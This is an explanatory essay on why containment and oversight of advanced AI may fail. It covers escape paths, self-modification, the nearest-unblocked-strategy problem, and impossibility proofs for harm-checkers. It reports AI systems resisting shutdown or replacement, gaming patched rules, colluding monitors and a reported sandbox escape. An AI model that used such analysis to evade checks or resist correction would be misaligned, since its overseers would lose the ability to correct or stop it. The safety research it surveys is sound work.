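# Escape paths and self-modification as reasons control of advanced AI may fail

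## What the argument says

Containment and oversight are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe without depending on its good behaviour. Containment limits what the system can reach or affect, for example by running it on a machine cut off from the internet. Oversight means people or other programs check what the system does or proposes and can correct or stop it. A software company might use both on a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out long tasks with little human help. The agent works on an isolated computer, and an engineer reads each change before customers get it.

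Monitoring and containing an AI system are different from making it want the right things. A bank has a vault and auditors, but it also tries to hire honest clerks. The vault works whether or not the clerks are honest. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called the two approaches "capability control" and "motivation selection" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers now more often call them control and alignment. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control as monitoring a finished system and stepping in where needed, and includes containment in this category. It defines alignment as building or changing a system so that it has the behaviour, goals and values its makers intended.

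Control appeals to developers partly because nobody can inspect a system's goals directly. If the vault is good enough, the clerk's character matters less. The argument against leaning on it this way goes back at least to the early 1990s, and although its versions vary, most of them need the same steps:

1. The system has aims that its limits obstruct.
2. The escape paths open to it (courses of action that get round a limit its makers meant to hold) outnumber those its makers can list.
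3. A more capable system finds more of these paths.
4. The system can change itself.
5. A single failure may be irreversible.
6. So the makers cannot rely on control alone.

### How the premises hold up

A system has an aim, in this sense, if it picks actions by how well they would bring about some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a chess robot in a 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot plays no chess once it is switched off, so one that ranks actions purely by the chess they lead to will rank being switched off very low, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. It is less clear how well this describes real systems. Song and colleagues write that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, the leading systems of 2025 had. They also cite evidence of such systems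 working against control measures in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced. Such cases make the premise true some of the time, and those are the times when the limits have to hold.

The second premise rests on an asymmetry between the makers, who must close every escape path, and the system, which needs only one. Song and colleagues connect this difficulty with Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from cybernetics on which a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls to guarantee safety. The law seems to apply more strongly to oversight than to containment. An overseer needs a response to each thing the system might do, whereas a locked door can be far simpler than the person behind it because it works by removing options. Makers can therefore reduce the number of escape paths by limiting what the system can do, but this also makes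 the system less useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on control written for an online reading group, records his point that a confined AI must still interact with the world to be of any use, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Whether there are more escape paths than the makers have listed therefore depends on how much work they want the system to do.

A more capable system is then working against a list that someone drew up earlier, perhaps by studying weaker systems. One reply is that overseers can get stronger too. Researchers on scalable oversight, the study of how less capable systems or people might supervise more capable systems, try giving the overseer more computing power or having two strong systems debate in front of a weaker judge. Song and colleagues warn that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. The third premise therefore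 fails if checking improves as fast as the systems being checked.

Irreversibility separates this problem from ordinary engineering, where people learn from failures. In a 2014 piece for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, the legal philosopher John Danaher explains Bostrom's reasoning that controls have to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage over humans and might be impossible to constrain. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two objections. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to switching the AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly considers control an engineering problem, in which people who regret an AI's decisions change its algorithms. Kelly's reply is a good one as long as failures are small, visible and early, but the fifth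 premise is only that one of them may not be.

### What self-modification adds

The fourth premise does two separate jobs, and writers on the subject often slide from one to the other.

Self-modification can be an escape path. Some limits are part of the system itself, such as an instruction never to send money without asking or a trained habit of refusing certain requests. A system that can rewrite its instructions or retrain itself can remove these limits. This escape path depends on the first premise, because the system must have some aim that the limit obstructs. The natural remedy is to keep important limits outside the system, where it cannot edit them.

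Self-modification can also make earlier test results worthless, because the system that is running is no longer the one engineers tested. This can happen without any hostile aim. A change meant only to make the system faster can invalidate the results as thoroughly as one meant to deceive. Moving limits outside the system does not restore those results, so the makers have to test again after every change that matters, and they must know which changes those are.

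Changes of this kind come at several levels, some of them already familiar from consumer software.

| Level | What changes | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Notes or standing orders that the system reads before it acts | An email assistant notes that its user likes short replies, and writes short ones from then on |
| Tools and code | Programs that the system calls on, or the program that runs it | A bookkeeping agent writes a script for sorting receipts and uses it every month |
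| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that fix how a model turns input into output | A dictation app retrains overnight on its owner's voice |
| Successors | The system that runs next, whether an edited version or a new one | A customer-service chatbot drafts the practice conversations from which its replacement learns |

Nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way an overseer can read a note about short replies. A successor may differ from its predecessor at every level at once. The table has no separate row for goals because a change at any of these levels might alter them.

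Writers disagree about whether a capable AI would choose to modify itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the standard account that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Kelly considered AIs reprogramming themselves the least likely of many scenarios. He pointed out that evolution seems to have made it hard for people to rewrite their own minds, perhaps because easy access to one's own basic workings is a disadvantage. Omohundro expected self-improvement but called it a very sensitive action, since a change that subtly altered the system's goals would do damage, by its present standards, for the rest of its future.

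These doubts weaken the case for self-modification as an escape path. They weaken the worry about stale checks much less, because that worry applies even when the system doesn't initiate the change, as with the dictation app, which retrains because its makers built it to.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early version of the argument. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he thought,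 the prisoner would surely come up with advice that the captors found helpful and that incidentally set the prisoner free. The thought experiment assumes a good deal, including the enormous speed advantage and captors who act on what they hear. Vinge's objection to built-in rules would hold even if the rules worked perfectly. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition in markets and between governments would favour the more dangerous model.

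*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a reason why a system might resist its limits. It describes several "drives", tendencies that advanced systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is goal preservation. If a system has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them, it will judge any proposed change to that function by the one it has now. By that standard, pursuing something else nearly always looks like a loss. (Later writers worked this out formally.) In his talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions and found one of them interesting. In a conflict, an agent might gain by adding a taste for costly retaliation to its utility function and letting its opponent see it, as a deterrent. Goal preservation gives a system reason to resist correction by its makers, but also to keep its goals intact through its own upgrades, which would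 be welcome if the goals were good. Omohundro also said that a system whose goals favour a change would treat barriers to self-improvement as "problems to solve", and he thought trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless.

In *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach, though they thought such a system might well be safer than an unrestricted one. Bostrom's book two years later sorted the control methods into four kinds. Boxing limits the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that the system benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or information, which is difficult because a strong system may infer a lot from very little.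 Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that trigger a shutdown if it crosses a set limit. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide, summarizes Bostrom's view that these methods, together called capability control, are a short-term measure, and that people will at some point want to select what the system is motivated to do.

### Can anyone control such a system for good?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than any of these writers and holds that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including Yampolskiy. In this reconstruction, he likens a system that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. To guarantee such safety, someone would have to write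 the most complex software in history without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more, while the software kept learning, modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. On this view, formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it, least of all for a system that modifies itself, and there is no second attempt when human existence is at stake.

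The comparison with perpetual motion is stronger than the rest of the reasoning supports. A law of physics rules out perpetual motion machines. For control, the nearest equivalents are proofs that no single program can correctly sort every safe program from every unsafe one, and those proofs don't rule out checking particular programs. Not every bug opens an escape path, either.

The word "permanent" matters to the argument because even a small yearly risk can add up. Suppose control of a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one failure is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If instead the yearly chance starts at one in a thousand and halves every year as the makers learn, the total chance of failure over all time stays below one in five hundred. Whether permanent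 control is likely to succeed therefore depends on how the yearly risk changes over time.

Yampolskiy expects systems to keep growing more capable and harder to control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said on the same podcast that the risks are overstated and that gradual development will keep them manageable. He argued that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures and that new methods spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about forecasts and about cause and effect, including how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure.

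*The Singapore Consensus* takes no side on the argument. Song and colleagues describe secure containment as "a growing challenge" as systems act more independently and gain access to the internet. They list it as an open research problem, along with corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. They repeat an earlier international report's finding that experts range from those who think losing control within several years is implausible to those who think it likely. In 2025 there was broad agreement that the systems of the day could not yet cause a loss of control.

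### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who accept some or all of the premises often state the conclusion ambiguously. They may mean that nobody can guarantee control, that control will probably fail, or that control is useless.

The claim about guarantees is the easiest to support. If makers cannot list the escape paths, and the system that runs may differ from the one they tested, they have no guarantee. Song and colleagues say that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave, and that even a formal proof holds only under its assumptions. Jet engines and nuclear reactors also lack absolute guarantees, but people accept them because engineers can quantify the risk. The lack of a guarantee becomes alarming when the fifth premise is true and nobody can quantify the risk.

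Showing that control will probably fail takes more than counting conceivable escape paths. It requires knowing how often a system's aims conflict with its limits, how often it finds an escape path when they do, and how often an overseer catches it in time. These quantities are empirical and will differ between systems and sets of safeguards. Song and colleagues accordingly ask researchers to estimate how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed.

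None of the premises implies that control is useless. Omohundro comes closest to saying so, but he was writing only about attempts to prevent self-improvement. A safeguard that will eventually fail can still lower the risk this year and give people time to develop something better. *Superintelligence 13* makes this point but cautions that boxing and tripwires may only hold back a superintelligence until someone less careful builds an unconfined one, though a confined system might help people reach a more stable situation first. Combining safeguards also helps. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a system searching for ways around both may find a single path that defeats them.

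## Forbidding one plan at a time: the nearest unblocked strategy

Forbidding an unwanted behaviour works less well on an optimiser, a system that compares many possible plans and picks the one that scores highest by some measure, than on most software. A company whose scheduling assistant double-books meeting rooms can add a rule against double-booking. For most software that solves the problem, because nothing in the program favoured double-booking.

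Suppose that an optimiser's highest-scoring plan does harm and scores 90, while its best harmless plan scores 40. The makers penalise the harmful plan by 100 points, which drops its score to −10. The system then moves to the next-best plan, which may be a slightly different version of the first that scores 89 and isn't covered by the wording of the penalty. Such versions are likely to exist, because plans that resemble the first probably share whatever made it score well. The system will choose the harmless plan only after the makers have ruled out every harmful plan that scores above 40.

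### The happiness example

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, described this problem in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He imagines a system whose goal is human happiness, which it measures by the state of people's brains. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power, which lets it conceive of giving people heroin. They notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for that. The system gets a little smarter and considers cocaine. The programmers penalise every officially prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They broaden the penalty to cover forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it considers having a separate machine do it, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After another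 penalty, the system goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But it keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and then it considers altering people's brains directly.

The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They can see what the system is planning, it doesn't deceive them, and it lets them change its goal until the end. Each penalty also works as written. The programmers still fail because the range of plans the system can find keeps growing. The system starts with a utility function *U*₁, and its best available plan is *X*₁. The programmers dislike *X*₁ and add a penalty *P*₁, giving a new utility function *U*₂ = *U*₁ + *P*₁. For a while, the best plan under *U*₂ is acceptable. Then new plans become available to the system, and the best of them is *X*₂, which resembles *X*₁ but differs just enough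 to avoid *P*₁. The programmers add *P*₂, and the cycle starts again.

Good behaviour after a patch therefore shows that no harmful plan the system can think of today outranks the safe ones, but it is weak evidence about the plans the system will think of after its next upgrade. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found something similar in four simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scoring rules. More capable agents often scored higher than weaker ones by the faulty rule but lower by the true one. In some cases the true score fell sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning.

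Yudkowsky expects the problem only when three conditions hold. First, the system must choose plans for their consequences, or run some other search in which the neighbours of a blocked plan pass the same test. Second, there must be too many possible plans for anyone to describe all of those neighbours. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. Third, the system's makers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess has far more possible games than anyone could list, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't need an endless series of bans on bad moves.

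He concedes that even the happiness story could end well if the system were corrigible enough to keep checking every new kind of plan with its users, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### Teaching a system the point of a patch

Stuart Armstrong, one of the Oxford researchers who wrote *Thinking inside the box*, illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while rushing its work. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid blue vases, then red ones, and keep adding colours. Armstrong proposed treating these patches as examples from which the robot should learn that its owners object to breaking vases. The robot has to generalise to some extent anyway, since even the ban on white vases must apply in every room and every kind of lighting. He hoped that a system given enough varied patches might infer restrictions quite unlike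 any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He left open whether it could do so without also learning to manipulate the people who supplied the patches.

Researchers have had some success with a related method on small problems. In simulated tasks from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), they gave an agent a faulty scoring rule, then corrected the rule using feedback about which behaviour was preferable. In a traffic simulation, they left out the reward for keeping vehicles moving, and a single round of feedback repaired the rule. But the researchers already had a correct rule to compare with, so these tasks didn't meet Yudkowsky's condition that the makers can't define what they want.

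Yudkowsky doubts that labelled examples will be enough to teach an AI what to avoid. He points out that "poisonous" is one word but covers a very complicated set of molecules. "Do this, but not in a bad way" involves even more complexity, and he thinks examples are unlikely to capture it all. This objection is probably weaker now, because training a language model on an enormous amount of human writing already gives it a fair representation of what people mean by "poisonous" or "bad". Its makers don't have to build the concept from scratch, but they do have to get the model to act on that concept rather than on something else that fits the same examples. The wrong lesson is sometimes simpler. If people show approval by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than "do what people want" and fits every example equally well.

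Yudkowsky suggests replacing the list of forbidden plans with a list of permitted ones. The makers approve certain categories of plan, and the system stays within them. If the makers forget something, they lose a useful plan instead of letting a harmful one through. But an approved category can still include harmful plans. For example, a system permitted to write to customers could send letters its makers would hate.

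### Eurisko changes its fleet

A well-known case of rule-makers patching against a machine predates Yudkowsky's article. In 1981 the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, with a fleet designed by his program Eurisko, which made discoveries by testing and revising rules of thumb. Each entrant had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and over a hundred pages of rules to obey. Lenat records in *Nature of Heuristics III* that the game's designers had modelled the contest on a computer and concluded that about twenty huge ships made the best fleet. Most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. It won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

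The organisers then changed the rules to exclude the designs Eurisko had found. They prohibited repairs to damaged ships, for example, which made one of its specialised ships almost worthless. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again. In a companion paper, Lenat wrote that the changes had introduced more loopholes than they removed. The organisers told him they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

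The episode supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Bans on particular designs failed even though the rule-makers knew their own game well. But the second fleet was far from a close variant of the first, since most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Eurisko had kept some general lessons, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs, and applied them to the new rules. The patches also created some of the new gaps, whereas in the happiness story a patch only removes options.

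Lenat also gave Eurisko a good deal of help. He reviewed its results about every twelve hours of running time, discarding rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. He acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the rulebook and little that would apply to real naval design. Johnson's account relies heavily on what Lenat told him, so it is only a partial check on Lenat's own.

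Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran the same kind of contest with a language model. They built 72 simulated sets of regulations, 32 of them modelled on real rules in which people had found loopholes that institutions later closed. They removed those closures and trained the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They never told it to look for loopholes. Whenever it succeeded by using one, their program patched the rules and training continued. Across the historical cases, the model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that institutions had closed. When given a growing list of patches to read but no further training, the same model found about 43%.

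Patches often closed only the shallow version of a loophole. The model then found subtler ones, and the search never converged. But Liu and colleagues' training design made this likely. It rewarded the model extra for beating its previous best score while obeying the current patches. Each patch responded to one successful strategy, and nobody looked for what the strategies had in common. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when strong search meets narrow patches, but much weaker evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. People who write rules can also run the same search on a draft to look for loopholes.

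### How many plans stay open

A long list of bans can be nearly complete and still fail. All the figures here and in the discussion of layers are invented, except where a source is named. Suppose that 100 harmful plans outrank the best safe one, and that the makers have a 99% chance of banning each, independently of the rest. The chance that they ban all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one stays open is about 63%.

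| Harmful plans that outrank the best safe one | Chance one stays open if makers ban each with probability 99% | With probability 99.9% | With probability 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Makers who get ten times better at banning plans gain almost nothing if the system meanwhile thinks of ten times as many.

An open plan matters only if the system finds it. A system that picked one of the 100 harmful plans at random would have a 1% chance of picking an open one. Under the same safeguards, a system that checks the plans one by one until it finds one nobody has banned will succeed whenever any plan is open, which is 63% of the time.

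The 63% also assumes that the bans fail independently. Suppose the makers instead write one general rule that has a 99% chance of covering all 100 plans and a 1% chance of covering none. On average, one plan in 100 still stays open, but the chance that the system has any open plan falls from 63% to 1%, because the rule blocks either all the plans or none. Armstrong wanted the robot to learn about vases in general to gain this advantage.

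### Layers, and what they share

Makers can also run each plan through several different checks. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful plans, independently of one another, all three will miss 0.1% of them. But if there is also a 2% chance that a shared fault defeats all three at once, the chance of missing a harmful plan rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Adding a fourth such check would lower this only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 1.1%.

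Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, uses a similar calculation to show that even a relatively small common cause can dominate the failure rate of two barriers. It suggests that two barriers are less vulnerable if they measure different physical quantities or rely on different technologies or power sources.

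Shared faults are harder to spot when the checks are computer programs. Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews evidence that AI-written programs have the same weakness. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors were independent. The review also cites a finding that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble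 it. Both results count against plans to have one strong model check another.

Alignment techniques may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine which of seven conditions would undermine each of seven techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a system that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

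Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one can all be adopted cheaply, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. A better pair is representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and debate between AI systems. Debate may expose a system that fakes good behaviour but is vulnerable if the two debaters collude. Representation engineering avoids the collusion problem but may not expose the faking. Neither solves the problem of a system that learns the wrong general lesson from its training, which Dung and Mai count as a weakness of six of the seven techniques.

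They reached these judgements by reasoning, without measuring any failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. The analysis omits monitoring and other controls on finished systems, but they consider these promising additional layers because such controls work so differently from training. If so, developers who already train a model on human ratings may gain more from a human reviewer or a locked-down computer than from a second way of training on ratings.

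Layered checks can also protect less well against a system that searches for a gap. If the three independent checks described earlier share no fault, each harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of passing all of them. If the system has 100 such plans and can work out privately which would pass, its chance of success is about 9.5%. If it can find out only by trying, and its makers shut it down the first time a check catches something, its chance stays close to 0.1%, because its first attempt will nearly always be its last. Layers therefore protect much better when the system can't predict what the checks will miss and people act on the first alarm. A check can also reject any plan it can't classify, which helps because no program can classify every possible program correctly.

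### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in a comment on Arbital. He agreed that a system built to maximise one thing, minus an improvised list of exceptions, "looks totally doomed", so he didn't expect anyone sensible to build one. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems would end up maximising something over a wide range of plans, whatever their designers intended. The later experiment by Liu and colleagues gives Yudkowsky's side some support. Training the model for a high score under a growing set of rules had much the same effect as giving it a goal with a list of exceptions, though nobody had written it such a goal.

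Christiano's reply is still relevant to the premise that the system has aims its limits obstruct. If training gives a system preferences under which no harmful plan outranks the best safe one, its makers don't need to ban any plans. Even partial success would help, since cutting the number of plans they have to ban from 100 to 10 lowers the chance that at least one is left unblocked from 63% to under 10%, even if each ban were no more reliable.

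Makers can also shorten the list by making the safe plan more attractive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this as "rewarding cooperation" in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. Makers might, for example, promise a system computing power or some influence over its own future in return for behaving well. The system has to believe the offer and want what is promised. Carlsmith expects this to work best on systems too weak to take more than their makers would offer.

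Carlsmith argues more broadly that restricting what systems can do deserves more attention than alignment researchers have given it. He accepts their main reason for doubt, that an advanced system might use strategies people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. He adds that defence can be hard even when both sides are equally capable. If one robber tries to steal a painting from a museum and an equally skilled robber guards it, the guard might be capable of thinking of any particular theft and still be unable to block them all beforehand, because there are so many.

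Carlsmith puts more hope in oversight than in closing every gap ahead of time, because recognising a harmful plan in progress is usually easier than listing every possible one. If a system is close to human level and people can recognise all of its harmful strategies, superhuman strategies are no longer a problem, but people still have to check often enough. He calculates that if a harmful plan takes five actions and overseers check one action in a thousand, they will miss it 99.5% of the time. Trusted AI systems would help by making frequent checks less resource-intensive.

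Carlsmith doesn't extend this optimism to superintelligence. Blocking the options of a vastly more capable system would probably require help from other better-than-human systems, and those might collude with the one they were guarding. He would therefore restrict early systems, use them for alignment research, and rely less on restrictions as the research matured. This plan is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's argument, since the bans and checks need to hold only for a while and only against systems with a limited range of plans. It fails if systems cross the threshold before their makers notice, and the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed make that harder to rule out.

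In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and entered another company's systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports conflicting views of what this shows. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. He also called the incident a wake-up call about security at the leading companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for a world where even the best practices aren't good enough.

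Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, blamed the container, saying that software environments of this kind are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect systems from the internet. She thinks technology companies have a very different idea of what counts as safe. If she is right, the incident is poor evidence about whether a capable model could escape a well-built container, but it is still evidence that a leading developer didn't use one when testing some of its most capable models. Several experts told Booth that too few details were public to judge how serious the incident was.

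An OpenAI employee told him that models had broken out before and that the company always tried to patch the gaps, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Physical separation of the kind Khlaaf described blocks every plan that depends on an internet connection, including those nobody has thought of, though it makes the AI somewhat less useful.

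## Proofs that no checker can clear every safe program

Makers who can't list every harmful plan might instead write a checker, a program that reads any other program and reports whether running it would do harm. A perfect checker would detect even harmful plans nobody had thought of, because it would determine what each program does. But mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no program can answer certain questions correctly about every other program. Whether a program does harm is one of those questions, but makers don't always need an answer for every program.

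### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers soon finishes, or halts, but one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether that program would halt on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that this is impossible.

Suppose somebody has written Predict, a program that can always tell whether a given program will halt on a given input. Anyone could then use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code as input. Contrary runs Predict to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Contrary runs on its own code, it therefore loops if Predict's answer is that it will halt, and halts if the answer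 is that it will loop. Predict is wrong either way, so it isn't a perfect predictor.

Even very short programs can raise the problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 4 = 2 + 2 and 8 = 3 + 5. A few lines of code can test each even number in turn and halt on reaching one that isn't. This program halts only if the conjecture is false, so Predict would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program halts. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved in late 2026.

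If a program halts, anyone who waits long enough will see it happen, but no amount of waiting will show that a program never halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to prove that a perfect harm-checker is impossible. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written Harm, a checker that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether running them would harm people.
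2. Choose any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out some action known to harm people.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nobody can do that, so nobody can write Harm.

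If T is the Goldbach search, for example, Harm would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The proof does not depend on what the harmful action is. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version, now called Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers only behaviour. A checker can easily decide whether a program's text has fewer than a hundred lines or contains a particular instruction.

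Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible, but they define containment strictly. A control strategy must stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. A checker that refuses every program fails this definition because it stops the harmless ones too. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can write a checker that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, not that a superintelligence could get out of a sealed box. An earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible in principle, but the published abstract limits the claim to "total containment".

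The proof also relies on some strong assumptions. The checker has to judge every program on every input. To apply the proof to a single superintelligent system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can run any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can harm people.

The programs in these proofs also have unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so a program that doesn't halt must eventually return to a state it has been in before. If nothing from outside interferes, it will then repeat itself forever, so a checker could in principle wait for a repeated state.

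Finally, the checker must always answer and never be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that makers could accept an approximate checker, with an error rate as small as they liked but never zero. They point out that people already trust their phones and run billions of programs without any proof of safety, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Makers can choose what they build

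Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. No checker can judge every program, but some programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

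Harm has to classify every program it receives, but developers can choose which program to build. They can drop a design if they can't tell whether it is safe. They need only one useful design that they can verify is safe.

The Goldbach search shows how much this helps. A mathematician looking for an exception can write a program that prints it and stops, and she has no reason to write one that harms people instead. The printing program does the same search, and a reader can see that it is harmless without knowing whether the conjecture is true, because nothing in the code could hurt anyone.

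The same example shows that a system's ability to run any program isn't enough to make its safety undecidable. The result of a computation must also be able to trigger a harmful action. If harm means opening a safe, a system that can only print numbers on a screen is harmless whatever it computes. It is much harder to rule out harm this way for an assistant that sends emails and moves money, because its makers can't simply delete the instructions for actions that are harmful in some circumstances and useful in others.

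Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of such checks with busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. They reported that, for about 40 machines with only five internal states, every attempt to prove that they run forever had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No general method can determine whether machines of every size halt, but the collaborators needed to deal only with five-state machines. The proof that no other five-state machine could beat the record holder came 35 years after the record holder was discovered.

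CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and could write its code to make verification easier. Alfonseca and colleagues had already written that formal verification works only for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They thought a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way because people would want it to work on problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that these problems aren't arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons.

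The disagreement depends on whether a highly capable system could belong to a class that its makers can verify, and neither side settles this. CSER's reply is strongest for programs that engineers write by hand. Today's leading systems get their weights from training, so their makers choose a training method and accept whatever program it produces. These weights are hard to check because there are billions of them and nobody has a precise definition of harm. The halting problem isn't the obstacle here, since a language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces. It does apply when a model writes and runs its own programs, because those programs can be anything. CSER concedes that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem proves that they must be.

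### Which rules finite evidence can settle

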